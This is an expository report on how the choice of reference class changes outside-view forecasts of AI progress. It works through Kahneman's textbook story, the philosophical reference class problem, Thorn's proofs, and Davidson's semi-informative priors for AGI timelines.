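# How the Choice of Reference Class Changes Outside-View Forecasts of AI Progress

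## Outside-view forecasting and the breadth of a reference class

An outside-view forecast predicts an event from the record of a set of similar past events, called the reference class, and leaves aside the event's particulars. Insurers price a new driver's policy this way, using the accident rate of drivers of the same age. The method appeals to people who forecast artificial intelligence because nobody can describe in detail how a capability that does not exist yet will come about, while inventions, software projects and test scores all have histories. Those histories differ, so choosing a different reference class can change a forecast from decades to months.

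One possible milestone is an AI model that succeeds half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. A forecaster who thinks such a model would transform working life might group it with earlier technologies that transformed work and society. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumed that there have been two such transformations in history and calculated that the chance of another in a given year is at most 1 in 130. On that basis, the milestone has less than a 1% chance of arriving in the next twelve months.

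Another forecaster might group a model that a laboratory has scheduled for release in a year with software projects, which tend to overrun. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) lists the allowances that British planners should add to the budgets of public projects, and for IT projects these range from 10% to 200%. The allowances are for costs, but if schedules slip in the same proportion, which is a large assumption, the model would arrive in thirteen months to three years.

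The milestone can also be expressed as a time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. Going from 27 hours to the milestone's 167 takes a little over two and a half doublings, so if the trend continues, models will reach the milestone in nine or ten months, around September 2027.

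None of these forecasters has made an arithmetical mistake. They disagree about what sort of thing a month-long AI software worker is.

### The textbook that took eight years

The vocabulary comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman explains it with a story from the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and most answers were close to two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum specialist, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the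 present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

Fox had answered the question in two ways. The estimate on his slip of paper was an inside view, a forecast made by reasoning about the causes and details of the case at hand, such as the number of chapters and the weeks each would take. His recollection of the other teams was an outside view. The other teams were the reference class, and the 40% was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in that class. Kahneman recommends starting from the prediction one would make knowing only the case's category, then adjusting it.

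*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department, traces the error in planners' forecasts to the many small ways in which a plan can fail. Planners ignore each one because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large. With twenty independent mishaps at 5% each, that chance is 64%. A forecast that ignores a project's details can be more accurate because the record of similar projects already includes the strikes and illnesses that nobody thought to list. Kahneman calls the near-perfect match between Fox's range and the actual eight years a fluke, and claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

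Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, reduced the method to three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Establish the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the present project in that distribution.

The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was for a tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoter had put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. A reviewing firm, Ove Arup, used the overruns of 46 completed rail projects to estimate that a rail scheme needed 57% on top of its base cost to have an 80% chance of staying within budget, which brought the total to £400 million.

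In the third step, the forecaster adjusts the class average using knowledge of the particular case, and Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for the size of the adjustment. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor estimates that they could pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough index of predictive skill. The corrected forecast moves 0.6 of the way from the class average to the editor's guess, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book of this type. So the less a forecaster can tell from the case itself, the more the forecast depends on the class average, and therefore on the choice of class.

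### Broad, narrow, nested and overlapping classes

Breadth, or granularity, is how broadly or narrowly a forecaster defines the class. Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable, but these requirements conflict. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed the same conflict in forecasting book sales. The class of all hard-cover novels allows the best estimate of the distribution, but its members have little in common. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them did. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

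Even official categories have borderline cases. British transport guidance classes a guided bus on wheels as a road project and a guided bus on tracks as a rail project. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, the wheeled bus needs 32% added to its cost estimate and the tracked one needs 57%, a difference of £25 million on a £100 million scheme.

Some reference classes are nested, as novels are within books. Others overlap, sharing the case of interest although neither contains the other. *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, quotes a 2003 example from Dan Lovallo and Kahneman. A manager is considering building a plant to make olefins, a family of industrial chemicals, with a new processing technology. The obvious reference class is existing olefin plants. Lovallo and Kahneman suggest that other chemical plants built with new technologies may be a better guide, because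 the new technology may affect the outcome more than the product does.

| Reference class | Plants | Over a year late | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chemical plants | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Olefin plants | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Plants with a new technology | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Olefin plants with a new technology | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Olefin plants are a subset of chemical plants, so a forecaster who narrows the class from chemical plants to olefin plants gets a closer match but fewer cases. The choice between olefin plants and new-technology plants doesn't involve that tradeoff. The two classes share only two plants, too few to draw conclusions from, and the manager has to decide whether product or novelty makes a plant late. Philosophers call the general difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. Kahneman later suggested looking at more than one class, in a 2023 interview excerpted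 by the blog Conversable Economist.

Forecasting AI milestones can involve choosing between nested reference classes or between overlapping ones. METR's series of time horizons is nested inside the class of all AI benchmark series. Transformative inventions and software projects are overlapping classes. An AI that can complete month-long software tasks may belong to both, but most software projects are not transformative, and some transformative inventions, such as the steam engine, were not software projects.

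### What a class supplies, and what it is asked about

The three opening forecasts were in different units as well. A reference class can give a frequency, such as Fox's 40% or the rate of about 1 in 170 per year at which mathematicians settle notable conjectures, according to figures Davidson cites. It can give a waiting time, such as the median of 75 years that the eleven ambitious scientific and technological efforts Davidson lists took to succeed. It can also give a growth rate, such as METR's 3.6-month doubling.

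Converting between these units requires assumptions. A 1 in 170 chance per year gives even odds after about 117 years only if the chance stays constant. A waiting time computed from successes alone is too short because it omits the efforts that never finished. Davidson tries to adjust for this selection, and Fox gave both the share that gave up (40%) and the time the rest took (seven to ten years).

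Forecasting a date from a growth rate also requires a starting level and a target level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Applied to the 27-hour starting point, a shift of that size would move the September 2027 date earlier or later by a little over four months.

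Forecasters also choose how broadly to define the milestone, independently of how broad the reference class is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broad milestone, which Davidson defines as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A particular score on one test is a narrow milestone. Someone who extrapolates the scores of language models all the way to AGI is using a narrow class to forecast a broad milestone. Someone who predicts when AI will win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad from how often research fields achieve their ambitious goals is using a broad class to forecast a narrow one.

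The wording of the milestone matters much more in some of these pairings than in others. Davidson thinks small changes in the definition of AGI would probably not affect his judgments about the classes. On METR's curve, raising the milestone from one month of work to two adds a doubling, which makes the forecast 3.6 months later. A claim that the outside view puts AGI a long way off can therefore depend on the definition of AGI as well as the reference class.

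### Other things people call the outside view

Forecasters who say they took the outside view may not have used a reference class at all. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed what people had meant by the phrase in hundreds of conversations, working from memory. The list included reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, an intuitive average of several methods, adjustment for a suspected bias, deference to experts or markets, distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction, and gut feeling described as a prior. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared both on this list and on his corresponding list for “inside view”.

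Kokotajlo's main complaint is that other methods called the outside view benefit undeservedly from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. Experiments have shown that people predict better when they consult the record of similar cases, but those experiments don't support doubting a claim because it sounds weird. He opens with an unnamed person's remark that one must use outside-view considerations to understand an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better after several takeoffs. Kahneman and Tversky would probably have agreed, since they counted predicting the date of a cure for leukemia among the essentially unique problems, for which little or no relevant record exists.

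His remedy is to drop the phrase and name the method. He describes analogy as reference class forecasting with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the resemblance loose, as when people compare AI to the arrival of a new intelligent species. Deference means adopting someone else's forecast, and it becomes reference class forecasting only if the forecaster has checked how often such people were right before. Two readers who reviewed the post wanted to keep the old terms. One thought they marked a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

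That difference is one reason this report treats trend extrapolation as the narrowest kind of reference class. Someone who extends METR's curve uses earlier stretches of the series as the past cases and forecasts that the next stretch will resemble them, without needing a theory of why models improve. Putting the curve on the same scale of breadth as software projects and past inventions also lets us ask what a forecaster gains or loses by moving from one to another.

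Some would object to treating the earlier stretches of a trend as a reference class. The mildest objection is that Kokotajlo gives trend extrapolation its own entry. Another is that the stretches are hardly independent cases, since the same laboratories and the same spending lie behind all of them. A more awkward objection is that Kahneman's team had also extrapolated, projecting the rest of their work from the time their first two chapters had taken. Kahneman gives this as an example of the inside view going wrong, because the early chapters were easier and the team's enthusiasm was at its peak. Flyvbjerg, retelling the story, also counts the extrapolation of current trends as part of the inside view. A benchmark series covering many models over several years is a better sample than two chapters, but it also includes no similar effort that stalled, whereas Fox's other teams were useful because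 40% of them had.

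## What philosophers say about choosing a class

The manager who had to choose between olefin plants and new-technology plants faced a problem that philosophers have argued about since the nineteenth century. In *The Logic of Chance* (first published in 1866), the English logician John Venn imagined a man named John Smith who has tuberculosis and is deciding whether to live in Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so both rates apply to him, and they support opposite choices. Venn thought that without further data "we can come to no decision".

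He admitted that the figures were fanciful, but they can both be true. Suppose 1,000 English people and 100 consumptives of all nationalities live in Madeira, and ten people belong to both groups. Madeira harms ten of the 100 consumptives and benefits the other 90. The ten it harms could be the ten English consumptives, or all the English consumptives could be among the 90 who benefit. The overall rates for English people and for consumptives are the same in both cases, so nobody can use them to work out the rate for people like Smith.

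When reference classes give conflicting answers, knowing the overall totals can sometimes settle the question. In a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. In one version, the crowd includes ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. Philosophers use the case to show how far apart the answers can be, but if Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there, the totals show that he paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. People who forecast AI have no counts nearly this complete.

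### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Smith also comes from some part of England and lives in some district, and each further fact about him defines a smaller class. Venn rejected the smallest classes because they contain too few people to give a stable average, a reason he called practical rather than theoretical.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach made this a rule in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). A forecaster should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English consumptives in Madeira, but if nobody has studied them, the rule gives no answer. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, explains that Reichenbach accepted this and thought the only option was to collect data on the overlap.

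Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, objects that "reliable" is vague. Reliability comes in degrees, but the rule needs a cut-off. Someone who trusts a record of 50 olefin plants will forecast a 10% chance of a long delay, while someone who insists on 200 plants will have to use all chemical plants and forecast 20%.

Hájek also points out that narrowness is only a partial ordering, so some pairs of classes can't be ranked by it. Olefin plants and new-technology plants only partly overlap, so neither class is narrower, even though there are 50 of one and 20 of the other. Several classes can therefore tie for narrowest. If two plants are too few for reliable statistics, Reichenbach's rule leaves the manager with both 10% and 60%.

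In AI forecasting, the rule favors METR's time-horizon series over the class of all AI benchmarks, as long as the series is reliable enough. It doesn't help a forecaster choose between the class of transformative inventions and the class of software projects.

### Theories of probability and the choice of class

Philosophers have usually treated the choice of reference class as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class, because frequentists have to say which class. Hájek argues that most rival theories face the same problem in another form.

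The classical theory divides the possibilities into equally possible cases and counts them, so the answer depends on how one divides them. If the cases are "AGI arrives this decade" and "AGI does not arrive this decade", the probability that AGI arrives this decade is one half. If they are "this decade", "next decade", "later" and "never", it is one quarter. The logical theory defines probability as the degree to which some evidence supports a hypothesis, and someone has to choose the evidence. "Smith is English" and "Smith is consumptive" support different conclusions about how Madeira would affect him. The propensity theory defines probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features of Smith's situation belong to the set-up.

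The reference class problem also affects many subjectivists, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. They hold that a reasonable person's beliefs should match known frequencies, so they have to say which frequencies. Subjectivists who ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other avoid the problem. But Hájek objects that their view lets Smith believe almost anything about Madeira, which makes it unclear why he should use such a probability to decide where to live. Hájek calls accounts of this kind "no-theory" theories.

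A version of this dispute arises in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities for individual patients as credences, or degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the problem, since a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations bear on the patient. The same reply applies to a forecaster who presents a date for AGI as a personal credence. If the credence came from a base rate, the forecaster still chose a reference class. Otherwise, we need some other reason to take it seriously.

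Hájek then separates two problems. The metaphysical one asks which class gives Smith's true probability of surviving. Hájek answers that no class does, because every probability is conditional on something. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B, but Hájek takes conditional probability as basic. Smith therefore has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is an Englishman of 50, and another given that he is also consumptive, and the two don't conflict. The forecasts for a month-long AI software worker don't conflict either. The chance of one within a year is below 1% given only that it belongs to the class of transformative inventions, and much higher given that METR's trend continues.

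Hájek concedes that we still face the epistemological problem of choosing which of these conditional probabilities to act on. Smith faces it when deciding whether to go to Madeira, as does a government deciding how soon to prepare for AGI.

Even the conditional probabilities may be less definite than Hájek suggests. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that two mortality tables can give different rates for the same description of a person. Davidson's figure of 1 in 130 has the same problem, because it depends on how many transformations of work and society one counts, as well as on whether AI belongs among them.

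### The case for the narrower class

When one reference class is contained in another, almost everyone prefers the narrower one. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn gives a proof for this preference, observing that the philosophers who recommend it have hardly argued for it because it seems so plausible.

Divide a population of events into the finest groups that a forecaster can tell apart. The forecaster has to give every event in a group the same probability, a condition Thorn calls being principled, and it rules out an oracle who simply knows which events will happen. Suppose a proportion p of a group's events happen, and the forecaster assigns each of them the probability r. The squared error of a forecast is (1 − r)² for an event that happens and r² for one that doesn't, so the average over the group is

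p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other part is zero when r equals p, so the best forecast for each group is the group's own frequency. A forecaster who uses a broader class's frequency will do worse in every group whose rate differs from it.

In the chemical plant example, forecasting a 20% chance of a long delay for all 200 plants gives an average squared error of 0.160. Forecasting 60% for the 20 plants with a new technology and 15.6% for the other 180 lowers the error to 0.142.

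Thorn proves the result for all proper scoring rules, under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not. If 20% of a group's events happen, a forecaster who says 20% for each event has an average absolute error of 0.32, while one who says 0% averages 0.20. Thorn concedes that readers who favor linear scoring like this may not find his proof persuasive.

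He also states the other conditions, which are that the forecaster must know the exact frequency in each of the finest groups and must make a forecast for every member of the population or for members picked at random. Insurers come close to meeting these conditions because they have thousands of drivers and years of accident records. Someone forecasting AGI makes one forecast about one event, which nobody picked at random, and has no exact frequency for any class that contains it.

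The preference for narrowness also fails without some limit, because the narrowest class that contains AGI has AGI as its only member. The frequency of success in that class is either 0 or 1, and nobody will know which until the question is settled. Thorn therefore extends the proof from known frequencies to expected ones, which are averages of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. The narrowest class then gives the best expected accuracy, but only relative to the forecaster's own expectations about that class.

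### Narrow classes with little data

In practice, the forecaster knows a narrow class's frequency only from a sample, and a small sample can be misleading. Let the true rate in the narrow class be p and let the forecaster have n independent cases from it. The rate in those cases will differ from p by chance, and the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n. The broad class has so many cases that its rate is practically exact, but it is the rate of the wrong group. Its squared error is the square of the gap between its rate and p. The narrow class gives the better estimate when

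n > p(1 − p) / gap².

If the true rate is 20% and the gap is ten percentage points, the threshold is 0.16 divided by 0.01, so the narrow class gives the better forecast only when it has more than 16 cases.

| True rate in the narrow class | Rate in the broad class | The narrow class needs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 4 cases |
| 20% | 30% | 16 cases |
| 20% | 25% | 64 cases |
| 1% a year | 2% a year | 99 years |

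The last row is the most relevant to AGI. AI has been a research field since 1956, so its own record has 70 yearly cases. A broad class would give a better estimate than that record even if the class's rate were twice the true one.

To use the formula, the forecaster must already know the gap, and so the true rate. Estimating the gap from the sample doesn't work well either. With 16 cases and a true rate of 20%, the typical chance error in the sample is ten percentage points, the same size as the gap. So when the two classes are about equally good, the forecaster can't tell from the sample which is better. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but the stretches of METR's curve are not, so the curve effectively supplies fewer cases than data points.

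Philosophers call this the conflict of narrowness and precision, and Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed rules for it. They compare the range of possible frequencies for each class. If the narrow class's range contains the broad class's range, the forecaster uses the broad class, because it is more precise. If neither range contains the other, the forecaster uses the narrow class. Suppose that 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, and that a survey can place the figure for 32-year-old Austrian men only between 20% and 50%. Because 27.3% falls within that range, Kyburg and Teng would give a 32-year-old Austrian man a 27.3% chance of smoking.

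Under Kyburg and Teng's rules, a small change in the broad rate can make the forecast jump. If the narrow range is 20% to 60% and the broad rate is 20%, the forecast is 20%. If the broad rate is 19%, the forecast is the whole range from 20% to 60%. The Ace Urn puzzle shows another weakness. A company fills urns with red and black balls, and 51% of all its balls are red. In its Taiwan division, the share of red balls is somewhere between 1% and 52%. For a ball from a Taiwanese urn, the rules give a 51% chance of red, so anyone who follows them will bet on red, even though black is more likely across almost all of the Taiwanese range.

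Thorn tries to avoid the conflict by using the broad class to estimate the rate in the narrow one. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in an army company are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). One soldier, Bill, belongs to the company's ten-person command unit, which has either two or three NCOs. Thorn considers every possible ten-person group in the company. Groups with two NCOs slightly outnumber those with three, so the unit's expected share of NCOs is a little under 25%, and that is Bill's probability of being one. When nothing is known about a narrow class, its expected rate is the same as the broad class's, which in this example is exactly 25%.

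Oddly, raising the higher of the two possible numbers of NCOs can lower the forecast. If the unit has either two or four NCOs, Bill's probability is about 27%. It falls to about 25% with two or five, and to about 22% with two or six. Groups with six NCOs are so rare among random draws that the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the unit has two.

This would be reasonable if the command unit were picked at random, but armies choose command units for their rank and experience, and forecasters single out AI because they suspect it differs from other technologies. Treating a narrow class as a random draw from a broad one therefore underestimates the chance that their rates are far apart. A forecaster can instead allow for a large difference at the start and then use the narrow class's own cases to estimate its size, which is roughly how partial pooling works.

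### Two classes and no data on the overlap

Thorn also disagrees with Reichenbach about overlapping classes. He thinks a forecaster can often draw a conclusion without data on the overlap. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor of his building. In that building, 60% of residents with south-facing apartments own a car, as do 40% of third-floor residents. Nobody has counted the residents in both groups.

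Suppose for simplicity that there are ten residents in each group. Pair every south-facing resident with every third-floor resident, and keep only the pairs in which both people own a car or neither does. Six owners paired with four owners make 24 pairs, and four non-owners paired with six non-owners make another 24. Half of the remaining pairs are owners. Robert paired with himself is one of the remaining pairs, because he either owns a car or doesn't. Thorn argues that this class of pairs is more specific than either of the original groups, so it takes priority over both, and Robert's chance of owning a car is 50%. For rates r₁ and r₂, the formula is

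r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

Two classes that each have a rate of 60% combine to give 69%, while combining a class with one that has a rate of 50% leaves the first class's rate unchanged. The inference no longer applies once the forecaster has data on cases that belong to both classes.

Thorn's formula works for Robert partly because even odds are a natural starting point in his case. They are not for the chemical plants, since only 20% of all plants have long delays. Suppose the manager had no records of olefin plants with a new technology. The formula would combine the 10% rate for olefin plants and the 60% rate for plants with a new technology into a 14% chance of a long delay. But compared with the 20% rate for all plants, a new technology is a strong warning, while being an olefin plant is only mildly reassuring. If the manager starts from 20% and treats product and novelty as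 independent pieces of evidence, the answer is 40%. The formula would match this calculation if half of all plants had long delays.

This problem is severe for forecasts of rare events. Take an invention that belongs to two classes, each with a success rate of 1% a year. The formula gives it a chance of about 1 in 9,800 a year, or 1% over a century. But each class's chance of success over a century is 63%, and combining those figures instead gives 75%. A method whose answer changes this much with the unit of time can't give a date for AGI. Reichenbach was too strict if he meant that nothing ever follows from two overlapping classes, but what follows depends on a background rate and an assumption about how the classes interact, both of which the forecaster has to add to the data.

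### Many forecasts and single events

A forecaster can learn very little from one outcome about which class was better. Suppose the true rate is 20%, and one person forecasts 20% while another forecasts 30%. The first person's squared error is lower by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.08. It takes roughly 250 independent events to clearly distinguish the better forecaster's advantage from chance.

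*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) proves that two parties who share their data can't go on disagreeing substantially about a large number of cases. Suppose two models have each forecast 1,000 questions about benchmark scores, one by extending trends and the other from how fast past technologies spread. On 200 of the questions, the trend model gives 70% and the technology model gives 40%. Those 200 questions can be treated as a new reference class, and the share that came true can be compared with each forecast. Whatever that share is, at least one model is off by 15 points or more on average. If 45% came true, the trend model was 25 points too high, and lowering its forecasts for that class by 25 points reduces its average squared error there by 0.0625.

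The two parties then look for the next large set of questions on which the models disagree, and repeat the correction. Each round reduces the squared error of at least one model, and squared error can't go below zero, so the process has to stop. It stops when the models nearly agree on nearly all questions. Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. Two weather models that both forecast a 50% chance of rain every day agree perfectly, even if a better forecaster could tell the wet days from the dry ones.

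The amount of data needed depends on how closely the models must agree. For models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, it takes about 34,000 data points to bring them within five points of each other on 95% of cases, and about 3,000 to bring them within ten points on 90% of cases. The data must come from the same distribution as the cases the models will be used on.

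Roth and colleagues discuss a man named Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom two models still disagree after being reconciled. They can say nothing about his true probability, but they can promise that there are few people like him. An institution could therefore feasibly refer each of them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favorable to them.

Benchmark scores partly resemble the large population. There are many benchmarks, new models keep producing scores, and forecasters can soon check their forecasts for the next few months. They can then compare broad and narrow classes and correct the worse ones. But the cases are less independent than they look, because a single strong model can raise the scores on dozens of benchmarks in the same week. Later models may also come from a different distribution than the ones that supplied the data.

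AGI is in Kasey's position, except that it has no surrounding population. It will first arrive only once, and there are no earlier AGIs on which to test which of two models predicts better.

Höltgen writes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". In his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which must leave out most of what is known about a situation. A method is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities for a set of events add up to the number of those events that happen. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so forecasters should pick a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets that matter for the decision. On this view, the decision would determine the choice of class.

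This works for an insurer, who cares about the total number of claims, but not for the manager, as the chemical plants show. One forecaster could give the two olefin plants with a new technology a 0% chance of a long delay, and another could give them 100%. If they slightly adjusted their forecasts for the remaining plants, both could be perfectly calibrated on all chemical plants, on olefin plants and on new-technology plants. The manager's plant is an olefin plant with a new technology, so calibration on these three sets doesn't limit its forecast at all.

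Höltgen grants that single decisions are harder. Someone who makes only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, can't count on being calibrated over so small a set, and he suggests that more caution may be sensible there. He still thinks a method's good record gives some reason to trust its next forecast, and he supports this with a bound on how often a sample can mislead. If a method's forecasts are too high by 20 points on average over a whole population, they will look less than five points too high in at most about 10% of samples of 200 and 0.4% of samples of 500. For samples of ten, the bound is 89%, so it gives almost no assurance.

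The bound applies only when the next forecast comes from the same population as the sample. A good record on benchmark questions is therefore a reason to trust the same method on AGI only if questions about AGI are similar enough to benchmark questions. A forecaster who judges that they are has chosen a reference class by reasoning about the specific case, which critics of the outside view would call an inside view.

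## Past inventions and ambitious research goals as the class

AGI has no earlier cases, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to take one from something else. Davidson's 2021 report is the fullest attempt to do this. He estimates how likely AGI is to arrive by the end of 2036 from the position of someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year since, this person has learned only how many AI researchers there are, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet.

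*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a person who has never heard of a chess program or a language model and has no idea whether AI research is going well. This person could still reason from the facts that a well-funded field is trying to build AGI, that scientific research has produced many impressive technologies over the last few centuries, and that developments as transformative as AGI are very rare.

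### Laplace's rule

Someone in that position could start with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for a person who knows only that it has risen on each of the last d days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely to begin with. The answer is then (d + 1)/(d + 2), the same as dividing sunrises by days after adding one day with a sunrise and one without.

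Davidson applies the rule to AGI by treating each calendar year since 1956 as a trial that could have produced it. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. That gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

The rule that gives 20% also gives absurd answers for 1956. Before any failures, it sets the chance of success at 1/2, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. These figures also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

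By 2020 the length of a trial hardly matters, since 768 monthly failures still give a 20% chance of AGI in the next 192 months. Davidson argues that these failures don't make the bad starting point harmless. Under Laplace's rule, the failures since 1956 are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But people knew before 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecast that ignores this will be too high. He compares the mistake to one in predicting how long a new building will last. If it has stood for a month, Laplace's rule gives about even odds that someone will knock it down within another month, although most buildings last far longer.

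### Replacing the 50%

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability. Call it 1/N. If the forecaster holds it with the firmness of one virtual success, as Laplace's rule does, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n). The fractions cancel as before, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

1 − (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m) = m/(N − 1 + n + m).

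The forecaster in effect adds N − 1 imaginary failures to the n real ones. The probability of success within the next m trials is then m divided by the total number of imaginary, real and future trials. Laplace's rule sets N = 2, which adds only one imaginary failure. The formula gives 50% when n is zero and m is N − 1, so someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

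For a forecast made at the end of 2020 about the years to 2036, n is 64 and m is 16. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 16/129, or 12%; 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%; and 1/1000 gives 16/1079, or 1.5%. These match the figures in Davidson's table. The middle column below leaves out the 64 failures to show how much difference they make.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 16 years, no failures yet | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
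|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The table shows why researchers' failure to build AGI since the 1950s is a weak argument that it must be far off. Those 64 years of failure greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected early success, but they barely change the forecast of a pessimist, who would have expected them. They also limit the forecast to at most 20%, however optimistic the starting point. But a forecast below about 5% has to come mainly from a starting assumption, as of 1956, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

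The number of virtual successes matters less. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With 0.1 virtual successes, the yearly chance drops to 1/600, which Davidson finds much too large a change. With ten, it drops only to 1/105, which he finds too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, values in that range give a 3.6% to 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

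In their joint review of Davidson's report, Hájek and Jeremy Strasser pointed out that the number of virtual successes also depends on the reference class. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members had all been about equally hard, a forecaster could be sure of the rate and use many virtual successes. But AGI is loosely linked to several different classes, each with varied members, so the forecaster should use few. The forecaster should therefore lower a rate drawn from a broad, mixed class faster as failures accumulate.

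### Four classes and their rates

Davidson chooses N by working out what each of four reference classes implies for the first-trial probability, then weighting each class by how relevant it seems. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

He thinks the most informative class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. This class has a good record of success. He lists eleven successes, with a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of them, N would be 76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 10%.

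But nobody has counted the failures. Davidson allows for them in his conservative estimate by assuming a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which makes the first-trial probability 1/300. The median wait is then 299 years, four times that of the list, though the factor of four is a guess about unrecorded projects. His optimistic estimate is 50% within 50 years, or 1/50. Because most experts think AGI is possible and several well-funded organizations are trying to build it, he also sets a floor of 1/3000, which gives AGI about a 3% chance in its first century. Davidson suggests that someone collect goals that were as central to their fields as AGI is to AI and count how many of them researchers achieved. Such a count would do more to settle the first-trial probability than further argument about which class to use.

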